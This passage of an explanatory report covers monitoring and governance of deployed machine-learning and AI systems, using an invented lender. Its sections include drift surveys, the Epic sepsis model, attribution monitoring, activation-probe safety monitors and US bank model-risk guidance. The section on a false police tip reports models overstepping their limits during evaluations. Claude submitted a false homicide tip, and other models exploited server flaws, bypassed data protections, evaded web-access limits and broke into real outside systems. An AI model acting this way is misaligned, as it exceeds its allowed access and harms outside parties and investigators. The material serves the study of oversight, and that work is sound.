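| Telling real drift from ordinary variation | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |
| Findings that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

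Twice as many sources offer help with recognising drift as complain about it. For unclear responsibilities and missing skills, three times as many complain as offer help. These counts are rough, because about two-thirds of the complaints come from papers and websites that present a tool, and their writers have a reason to stress the problem it solves. That bias makes it more striking that organisational problems are the second most common complaint, after difficulty locating faults.

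The last row of the table shows that many tools have features meant to make their findings easier to use, for example by identifying which inputs lie behind a change. However, these features mostly cover one component at a time, so they are less useful for faults that spread from one part of a system to another.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 people from 11 countries who work on machine-learning systems. Of these, 77% said they monitored systems in production. About 47% of all participants used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand, and 9% relied on complaints and comments from users.

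| Time to identify and fix a problem | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% |
| One to two days | 44% |
| Three to five days | 23% |
| A week or more | 16% |

These times cover only problems that somebody noticed. About three-quarters of the people who monitored had run into problems in production, compared with about half of those who did not. Companies may be more likely to monitor troublesome systems, but some people who had seen no problems may not have been looking for them. Only about 20 participants did no monitoring, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

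The 77% figure is probably too high for companies in general. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and direct messages, and people who monitor are more likely to answer a survey about monitoring. More than a third of the participants lived in Pakistan, and just over half had three years' experience or less with such systems. In an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, Zimelewicz and colleagues found that companies left most of their production models unmonitored.

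When the researchers asked what made monitoring difficult, only about 30 people answered. They complained mostly about the extra work and expense, including false alarms, and about setting up the tools. Problems with data, including missing outcomes, made up 8% of the difficulties they described. The lender would probably answer differently, because its loans take a year to go wrong, while many of these people work on products whose failures show up within days.

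### Obstacles inside and between companies

The results of NIST's workshops in April and May 2025 help explain why so much work remains after the alert. NIST held two workshops with outside experts and federal agencies, then a larger one with members of its AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Rao and colleagues, who published the results in March 2026, also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding others that those papers cited or that participants suggested. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into the six kinds of monitoring set out earlier, and into lists of gaps, barriers and open questions.

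Participants discussed human factors, such as how users behave and whether they understand a system, more than the papers did, and security less. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the human side of monitoring. That side is hard to monitor partly because user feedback is biased. One participant warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A lender that judged its chatbot by such a survey would hear mainly from unhappy customers and miss those who had believed a wrong answer.

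Missing outcomes appear among the barriers here too. One of the papers describes true results after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

Logs are another obstacle. When parts of a system run on different servers or belong to different companies, staff have trouble assembling one record of what happened. The provider of the lender's CV-screening tool knows when the model changed, and the lender knows which candidates it interviewed, but neither can work out alone what went wrong in a bad month. Participants said they had little insight into what outside applications did with their data. They also said that employees may use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no log.

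Cost and staff shortages affect every kind of monitoring. Long agent tasks are especially expensive to check, as is any process that needs a human reviewer. A shortage of experts also makes it harder to decide what to watch. One participant expected this shortage to lead to "blind spots and overconfidence".

Weak incentives may be the hardest barrier to remove. Suppliers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and companies under pressure to release products quickly have little to gain from publishing their failures. Internal procedures can also be a barrier. One participant said an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. Another said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly.

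The workshops can't show how common these obstacles are, because NIST collected opinions from people who chose to attend. Its report is also mainly about generative AI. Still, the workshop participants and the practitioners in the review complain about many of the same problems, most of which lie outside the detector itself.

### What public incidents reveal

Another way to judge monitoring is to examine known harms for evidence that it was in place. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) did this for 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They drew the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and excluded cases such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. They looked for evidence of the steps companies are expected to take under the EU's AI Act and data-protection law and NIST's voluntary framework.

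A review of 480 AI incidents found no evidence in 77.1% of them of the continuing monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Among incidents serious enough to require a report to the authorities, 82.9% of the records showed no sign of one. Companies discovered only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest.

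Those percentages depend heavily on how the researchers coded the incidents. They searched the incident reports automatically for keywords and combined the results with the database's own fields, such as the method of detection. Most reports are about the harm, so a company with an excellent monitoring team could be counted as having none because no journalist mentioned it. The researchers have not compared their codes with experts' judgements. They caution that the codes are not legal findings, and the AI Act's monitoring duty was not yet in force when the study appeared in May 2026.

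Among the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. This is the most dramatic result, but it partly reflects how compliance was coded. One of the two coding criteria was how the incident was detected, so an incident that a company found through monitoring was almost by definition evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues present internal monitoring as the most promising place to start, but acknowledge that the comparison is based on only 24 cases and that companies that monitor may be better run in other ways.

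The database also leaves out most of monitoring's successes, so nobody can calculate how often monitoring works from public failures alone. Suppose the invented lender's systems develop 50 faults over several years. Its staff catch and quietly repair 40, and a newspaper reports the other ten. The database would contain only those ten, all discovered by outsiders, although the lender had caught 80% of its faults.

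According to the reports, someone recalled, suspended or withdrew the system in 57.5% of the incidents, usually after the harm was public. If the keyword search is roughly right, many companies were able to stop a system once outsiders complained, but lacked earlier knowledge of the harm or someone willing to act on it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Poor performance can last a long time even when outcomes arrive quickly, as it did with a hospital model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 and sold it to hospitals. It scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

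Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63.

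| At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Patients who developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays in which the model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alerts for patients who developed sepsis | 843 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | 1,709 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors had already begun treating many of the flagged patients who did. Of all the patients flagged, 183 (one in 38) had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

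Hospitals already had the data they needed to check the model. A hospital normally knows by the time a patient goes home whether the patient had sepsis, and the model's scores were in the same record system. Someone still had to compare the two, using a definition of sepsis that didn't depend on the model. Epic's own figures may have made this seem unnecessary, and because the model was proprietary, outsiders had little other information about it.

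Staff noticed the false alarms sooner than anyone noticed the missed cases. A second 2021 study led by Wong found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% across 24 hospitals when Covid-19 patients arrived in spring 2020. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April. Nurses can see when an alert is wrong, but nothing distinguishes a patient the model has missed from any other patient. Similarly, the lender's loan officers may complain about a model that refuses obviously sound applicants but won't notice one that is slightly too generous to thousands of others.

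Epic disputed the Michigan results, arguing that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. In October 2022, three years after the last hospital stays in the Michigan study, the health-news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data first.

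In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later tested the original model using only its scores from before clinicians had recognised that a patient might have sepsis. It did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and whose records reflected that suspicion. The lender could make the same mistake with its fraud model if it counted flags raised after an analyst had frozen the account. To avoid this, it should record the time of each score and each human action, and judge the model only on scores from before anyone acted.

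### A false tip to the police

In 2026 an AI agent caused a different kind of failure, in which the evidence was a single action among a vast number. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

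Two organisations then had a record of what had happened, since Anthropic could log the model's actions and the police site had stored the tip. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. This saved investigators time, but also meant nobody there had a reason to ask where the tip came from. The police found it only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

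The police therefore learned of the tip after 81 days. That period includes the time Anthropic took to find the submission and any delay before it made contact. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. The others were running commands on a server through a software flaw, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on web access. The company called the real-world impact minimal, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and, Fortune reports, began to change the model's training.

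Keeping logs does not guarantee that anyone will find a harmful action recorded in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including one that recorded the fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across this set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator.

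Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those more closely. The search found the same four cases again and no others as severe. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would take a person more than 80 working years, so a company with logs on this scale has to rely on software to choose what people see. That choice depends on the search criteria, and a search for break-ins could easily miss a false statement on an ordinary web form, which Anthropic considers much less severe.

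If the lender turned its chatbot into an agent, it would have far fewer transcripts, but also far fewer people to read them. It could make the task manageable by selecting conversations based on what the agent did instead of what it wrote. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 conversations a month and sends something outside the lender's own systems in 200 of them. One employee could review all 200 by checking about ten each working day. It would be better still if the software held each message until the employee approved it. That would delay 1% of the conversations, but the employee could stop a false report to the police or a credit bureau before it was sent.

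## Using explanation methods inside monitoring

Staff who receive an alert usually know that a number has changed but not why. The software a lender uses to produce reasons for refusal letters can help them find out, because it can also show which inputs moved the model's estimates in a given month. A data scientist's work on explanations then improves monitoring too.

### Finding the cause of an alert

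Suppose the invented lender's refusals rise from 4,000 to 4,600 in one month, and applicants' average estimated risk rises from 10% to 13%. Six inputs have drifted past their thresholds, and checking all six feeds would take days. A data scientist computes SHAP values for this month's applicants, using last quarter's applicants as the comparison group. Each applicant's values add up to the difference between that person's estimate and the old average, so the monthly averages for each input add up to the full rise of three percentage points.

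The lender buys credit files from two bureaus, and the data scientist splits the result by bureau.

| Contribution to the rise, in percentage points (invented) | All applicants | Bureau A (40% of applicants) | Bureau B (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | +2.2 | +5.5 | 0.0 |
| Existing debt | +0.6 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Income | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| All other inputs | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | +3.0 | +7.2 | +0.2 |

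Payment history accounts for most of the rise, and only among Bureau A's applicants. If borrowers had started to miss more payments, Bureau B's files would probably show it too, so the data scientist suspects Bureau A's data feed. An engineer compares 20 of Bureau A's original files with the inputs the model received. The bureau used to send the code 999 for people who had never missed a payment, and now leaves the field blank. The lender's software replaces blanks with zero, which the model reads as zero months since the last missed payment.

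The engineer then restores the old code in a copy of the month's applications and runs the model again. Refusals fall back to about 4,000, which confirms the cause without relying on SHAP. The lender now has about 600 refusals to reverse. The letters to those applicants gave missed payments as the reason, which accurately described how the model reached its decision, but the data it used was false.

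A drift check on payment history also raised an alert, as did checks on five other inputs. The attributions let staff rank the six inputs by their effect on the estimates and start with the right one.

### Watching attributions for drift

The lender could also compute attributions every month without waiting for an alert. Naveed and colleagues list changes in attribution among the properties that companies monitor in predictive models, and large cloud providers sell tools for it. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes one that ranks the inputs by their attributions in live use and compares this order with the order in the training data. The comparison uses a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain:

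NDCG = [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(gᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here fᵢ is the input in position i of the live ranking, gᵢ is the input in that position of the training ranking, and a is an input's attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the two rankings match. If debt, payment history and income had training attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, swapping the first two in the live ranking would lower the score to 0.91.

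A ranking can miss large changes. If payment history had already ranked first, the fault in Bureau A's files could have left the order unchanged and the score at exactly 1. Comparing average attributions would catch that fault, but averages hide changes that raise some people's attributions and lower others'. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes a more thorough comparison, in which a second model is trained to distinguish live attributions from baseline ones. If it does better than chance, the attributions have changed, and staff can apply explanation methods to the second model to see which inputs it used to detect the change.

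Attribution drift can reveal faults that checks on single inputs miss. In another invented case, half of the lender's applicants have heavy debts and half have missed payments. The two problems usually go together, so 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither and 20% have one. The model estimates a risk of 20% for people with both problems, 6% for those with one and 2% for those with neither, for an average of 10%. A sorting error then attaches payment histories to the wrong people. Half of the applicants still have heavy debts and half still appear to have missed payments, so the population stability index for each input is zero. But only 25% now appear to have both problems, and the average estimate falls to 8.5%.

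A check on the estimates would catch this fall but not show its cause. SHAP would divide the fall equally between debt and payment history. Since neither input has changed on its own, staff would have good reason to check how the software matches the two sets of records. A drift detector that examines all inputs together could also find the fault. *FMMO* (2026) compares SHAP monitoring with such a detector, which compresses the inputs and measures how well it can rebuild them. However, that kind of detector does not use the model, so it also reacts to changes that do not affect anyone's estimate.

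The evidence that attributions work better than input checks is still thin. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) cites a demonstration by Mougan and colleagues that attributions can work better, but it used synthetic data. The paper also warns against the popular shortcut of expecting worse performance whenever an important input drifts. If the credit model treats all incomes above 60,000 alike, a rise from 70,000 to 80,000 among well-paid applicants would set off an alarm without changing any of the model's estimates.

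Computing attributions on live cases avoids that false alarm but not others. If the lender advertises to students, the contribution of income will change even if the model predicts students' defaults well. Retraining also causes false alarms. Caraker and colleagues found that a new random seed can reverse the ranking of correlated inputs, so the lender needs a new baseline for each version of the model.

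Like the population stability index, attribution monitoring also misses changes in the relation between inputs and defaults, because such changes leave every attribution the same. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* presents attribution drift as an early signal of falling accuracy that needs no outcome labels, but it can be such a signal only for problems that affect the inputs.

Explaining all 10,000 monthly applications with Kernel SHAP, at up to 50,000 model runs each, would take up to 500 million runs. A random sample of 500 would take up to 25 million and would usually be enough. If the contribution of payment history varies between applicants with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average over 500 people has a standard error of about 0.22 points, a tenth of the shift that the faulty feed caused. The sample has to include accepted applicants, so the lender can't simply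 reuse the explanations from its refusal letters. Tree SHAP would need much less computing, and the main expense would then be staff time spent on baselines and false alarms.

### Reading a language model's activations

For the chatbot, monitoring can draw on the language model's activations instead of attributions by input. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual starting point. Developers collect examples with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", record the activations in one layer of the model, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on them:

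p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system flags the text if p exceeds a chosen threshold. The language model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds only one multiplication per activation, while a monitor that is itself a language model has to process the whole conversation again.

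McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic examples to detect conversations in which a wrong answer could do serious harm, and found that the probes also worked on real data. Their online summary, *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, reports that the probes need about a millionth of the computation that comparable language-model monitors do.

Three AI developers published more detailed results in 2026. All three built their probes to detect people seeking help with serious harm.

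| Developer and target | Missed | Flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No comparable figure | 0.05% of live traffic | One fortieth of an earlier classifier |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | 9% of short harmful requests | 0.7% of ordinary short requests | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model monitor |
| Reflection AI: cyberattacks by agents | 7% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless conversations | 0.6% less output, with one extra chip |

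The Anthropic figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes uses a probe to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Some of the new system's flags may be correct, so its false alarms affect at most one exchange in 2,000. The previous system flagged 0.38% of traffic.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the Google DeepMind results, which informed the monitoring of the company's public Gemini models. The probe's miss rate ranged from 2% to 42% across five kinds of test, compared with 6% to 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash working as a monitor. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and left the doubtful ones, about 8%, to Gemini. This produced fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.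 With the same share of doubtful cases, the lender would pay a language model to judge only 1,600 of its chatbot's 20,000 monthly conversations.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the best-known rival in the comparison, a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text, caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag no more than 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because the probe was trained on over a million passages labelled by a language model, and the same labelling procedure produced the correct answers for the test. On short, isolated requests, the text monitors did better when false alarms had to be rare.

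Their overhead figures are also less favourable than the arithmetic suggests. Keeping the loss in output to 0.6% required a fifth graphics chip beside the four that ran the language model, or a quarter more hardware. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

False-alarm rates depend heavily on the traffic. Reflection AI's probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations in its main test but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. At those rates, a probe on the lender's chatbot would raise about 1,100 or about 110 false alarms a month, respectively. A probe that is accurate on short texts may not be accurate on long ones. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long texts cost 22 times as much, so they redesigned the probe instead.

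The lender would also have to retest an activation probe after every model update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe learns how one version of a model represents information, and that companies often change versions by training the model further or compressing it to make it cheaper. If the lender rents the chatbot's model, normally only the provider can run a probe at all. None of these results shows that a probe can recognise a wrong late-payment fee, the sort of error the lender worries about most. The lender would need its own labelled examples to find out.

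### The Barclays monitor

A flag from an ordinary probe doesn't include a reason. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, two analysts at the British bank Barclays, try to build a monitor that provides one. It reads a model's activations just before an AI agent takes each step. One probe estimates whether the step requires a tool, such as a market-data service, and another rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. The paper, published in May 2026, reports tests on public datasets, not on agents at work in the bank. The trade publication Risk.net covered the system in October in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (2026).

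The monitor first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites them as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. A language model then names selected features by summarising the passages that activate them most strongly. For example, a reviewer might see that a high-risk rating came from features about passwords and logging in.

Tatsat and Shater also trained probes on the raw activations, without the readable features. The errors below are for GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, on slightly different sets of test steps.

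| Error | Raw activations | Readable features |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a step that needed a tool | 18% (183 of 1,002) | 26% (267 of 1,027) |
| False alert on a step that needed no tool | 18% (170 of 933) | 23% (225 of 966) |
| Rated a high-risk call as low or medium | 23% (19 of 83) | 29% (20 of 69) |

The readable version makes more mistakes of every kind, so even this one tool requires a choice between explanation and monitoring. Tatsat and Shater accept the extra mistakes because they want evidence that auditors and investigators can use.

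Overall accuracy makes the risk probe look better than it is. The readable version rated 90.3% of tool calls correctly, but 876 of the 987 calls were low risk, so a monitor that rated every call low risk would have scored 88.8%. Tatsat and Shater also trained the probe on rough ratings that they assigned using keywords. On a second benchmark, the probe's ratings matched the expected ones less than half the time.

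The readable features explain less than an auditor might hope. The top five for GPT-OSS's risk ratings include one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which has no obvious connection with risk. Tatsat and Shater checked the features behind the tool-need estimates by switching them off. Removing the top ten reversed four of the monitor's ten decisions for GPT-OSS, but removing 200 reversed only one of ten for Google's Gemma 3 27B. They acknowledge that this test identifies what the monitor relied on but does not establish what made the agent act.

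The monitor was most useful for catching omissions. In a replay of test tasks, the agent failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that needed one, and the monitor flagged about three-quarters of these failures. If the lender's chatbot became an agent, a similar warning could stop it from quoting a balance without looking up the account. The lender would have to weigh this benefit against false alerts, which the monitor raised on nearly a quarter of the test steps that needed no tool. Tatsat and Shater give no figures for the monitor's cost or the delay it adds.

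### When an explanation points to the wrong cause

Even a correct attribution can mislead an investigator. The applicant in the earlier SHAP example had heavy debts and an estimated risk of 0.30. If the missed payments on file came from the faulty feed and the applicant had actually missed none, the estimate would have been 0.12 with the correct record.

| Invented applicant | True record | Faulty record | Change |
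|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of debt | 0.06 | 0.12 | +0.06 |
| SHAP value of payment history | −0.04 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| Estimated risk (average 0.10) | 0.12 | 0.30 | +0.18 |

SHAP attributes a third of the increase to debt, even though the debt figure is correct, because it divides the joint effect of heavy debt and missed payments between the two. Debt appeared in the table for Bureau A for the same reason. With a stronger interaction or several correlated inputs, staff could spend days checking a feed that works.

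An unfaithful explanation can do more damage. If the chatbot quotes the wrong fee and its explanation cites an old price list, staff may search the company's documents for a list the model never used. In both cases, before repairing anything, staff should change the suspected cause in a copy of the system and check whether the problem disappears.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations help AI agents work out what is wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than the baseline agents, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The test measured success on planted problems, so it doesn't show how much time explanations would save the lender's engineers on a broken data feed.

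The lender could test for itself whether attributions help investigators diagnose faults. It would plant 12 faults in a copy of the credit system and have investigators use attributions on six chosen at random. For each fault, it would record how long they took to find the right cause and how many wrong ones they pursued before finding it. Twelve faults would give only a rough answer, but a large difference would matter. With one real alert a month, saving two working days on each would free 24 days a year, slightly more than the month a data scientist might spend building the software.

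## Model inventories, ownership and audits

After finding the fault in Bureau A's files, someone at the invented lender would still have to decide whether to keep the credit model running while engineers repair the feed, how to reverse about 600 wrongful refusals, and when the repaired system is safe to use again. The drift alert and the attributions provide evidence for these decisions, but they don't give anyone the authority to make them.

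Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, distinguishes monitoring, which shows how a model behaves, from assurance, which settles whether it may stay in use. Alsayed, who works at a firm that sells AI assurance, argues that governance in many companies stops at monitoring. This is a particular problem when measurements conflict. Suppose the credit model refuses 48% of applicants under 30 and 38% of older ones, but accepted borrowers in both groups default about as often as the model predicts. The model looks unfair to young people by its refusal rates but accurate about them by its default rates. More monitoring would make both figures more precise without resolving the conflict. A person has to choose which measure counts, preferably before launch, when the results can't influence the choice.

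### The list, the owner and the power to stop

Governance starts with an inventory, a list of the models a company uses or is developing. The lender's could be short.

| System (invented lender) | Owner | People it affects | Tier | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | Head of lending | 10,000 applicants a month | High | Head of risk |
| Fraud model | Head of security | Customers whose accounts it flags | High | Head of risk |
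| CV-screening tool | Head of personnel | 600 job applicants a year | High | Head of legal affairs |
| Chatbot | Head of customer service | 20,000 conversations a month | Medium, or high if it can change accounts | Head of risk |

Each system has one owner because committee members can each assume someone else is dealing with a problem. The tier determines how thoroughly validators review a system before anyone approves its launch, and it can also guide spending.

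Someone other than a model's owner should have the power to stop it. The head of lending loses business whenever the credit model is switched off, so they have a reason to wait for more evidence. In the month of the faulty feed, each day of waiting led to about 20 more wrongful refusals. The lender could let the head of risk suspend a model on suspicion but require a validator's agreement to restart it, so that nobody could quietly switch a faulty model back on. Mistaken suspensions would take up some officers' time.

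An inventory is useful only if it is complete. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks have listed the browser extensions and personal AI accounts that their staff use. It argues that governance requires evidence that staff follow a policy against unapproved tools, not just the policy itself. The lender could compare its inventory with its software invoices and network records, though neither would reveal a chatbot on an employee's own phone.

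### What US bank regulators expect

Banks have worked with such rules longer than most companies have. The Federal Reserve issued its current guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three agencies expect it to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The invented lender is far smaller, so it would use the guidance only as a template.

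SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The credit model fits this definition, but simple spreadsheet arithmetic and a fixed rule that refuses applicants under 18 do not.

A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. The agencies separately consider a model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A simple scorecard that decides every loan has low inherent risk but high materiality, while a neural network that picks pictures for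 advertisements may be the reverse.

A bank may treat a model as immaterial if its exposure and purpose justify that, and then only identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Banks should also consider their models together. A lender's credit and fraud models might both rely on files from the same credit bureau, so one bad feed could affect two systems that look independent in the inventory.

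The lender should not copy this scheme unchanged, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank might reasonably call the CV-screening tool immaterial because it affects few people and little money, but an error would matter to an applicant wrongly ranked last. The lender's own tiers therefore need to include harm to the people its systems are used to assess, even when that harm costs the lender nothing.

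### Effective challenge and validation

The agencies expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others, such as the head of lending, to act on their findings.

The lender has ten responsibility staff, too few for a separate validation department. The developers of the fraud and credit models could review each other's models, but each might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. An outside reviewer for the highest-tier models would reduce that risk. The lender could also record what changed after each review. If 20 reviews in a row led to no changes, either the models were exceptionally good or the reviewers weren't challenging them effectively.

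The first of validation's three parts is conceptual soundness. For the credit model, this means examining its design, assumptions and choice of data. A validator would ask why the training records included only people whom loan officers had accepted. Where the theory is hard to check, the agencies accept either interpretability measures or a comparison with other models, so a bank can satisfy this part without explanation software.

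Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results. Suppose the lender checks one month's loans a year later.

| Risk band (invented loans) | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 60 | 63 |
| Medium | 1,800 | 90 | 88 |
| High | 1,200 | 150 | 195 |
| Total | 6,000 | 300 | 346 |

The counts in the first two bands are well within ordinary variation. In the high-risk band, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 23, so an excess of 45 needs a response. The agencies mention adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment, as well as overlays, which are corrections applied on top of a model's output. Until it had a better model, the lender could multiply the estimates in that band by 1.3. An estimate of 0.16 would then become 0.208, just above the lender's limit of 0.20.

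The remaining part is ongoing monitoring, whose frequency depends on the model's materiality and on how often new data arrive.

Validation normally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may prevent this. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. If the lender had to replace its credit model in a hurry, it might let the new one decide only small loans for the first month.

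### How the guidance changed from 2011

SR 26-2 replaced the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which had a similar structure but was more specific about who should do what.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
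| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

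Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the 2011 guidance with the new version, adds that the 2011 guidance discussed early-warning measures and the analysis of overrides in detail, while the new version omits both. Banks may still do this work, but risk managers can no longer cite the regulator's description of it to justify the spending.

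The agencies had reasons to loosen the rules. According to Orrick, banks had spent heavily on fixed validation cycles and paperwork, and industry feedback and recent OCC comments indicated that people were applying the guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. An annual review of a minor model takes time that validators could spend on the credit model. But a fixed date makes it harder for managers to postpone a review they would rather avoid. The lender could keep annual reviews for its high-tier models and review the others when something changes.

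SR 26-2 also states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. But a footnote says the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank won't be criticized just for lacking an inventory, but it might face action if it lost track of a model and the model caused large losses.

Regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group of state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

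### Rules for generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they are new and changing fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin, announced a coming request for information on how banks use them. A column in American Banker called it sensible to remove rules that do not fit, but risky to remove them without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, a validator and performance limits, but in a network of agents, errors pass from one agent to the next, and there may be nobody responsible for the whole chain.

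The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents. The OCC suggests that banks classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has to act, and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

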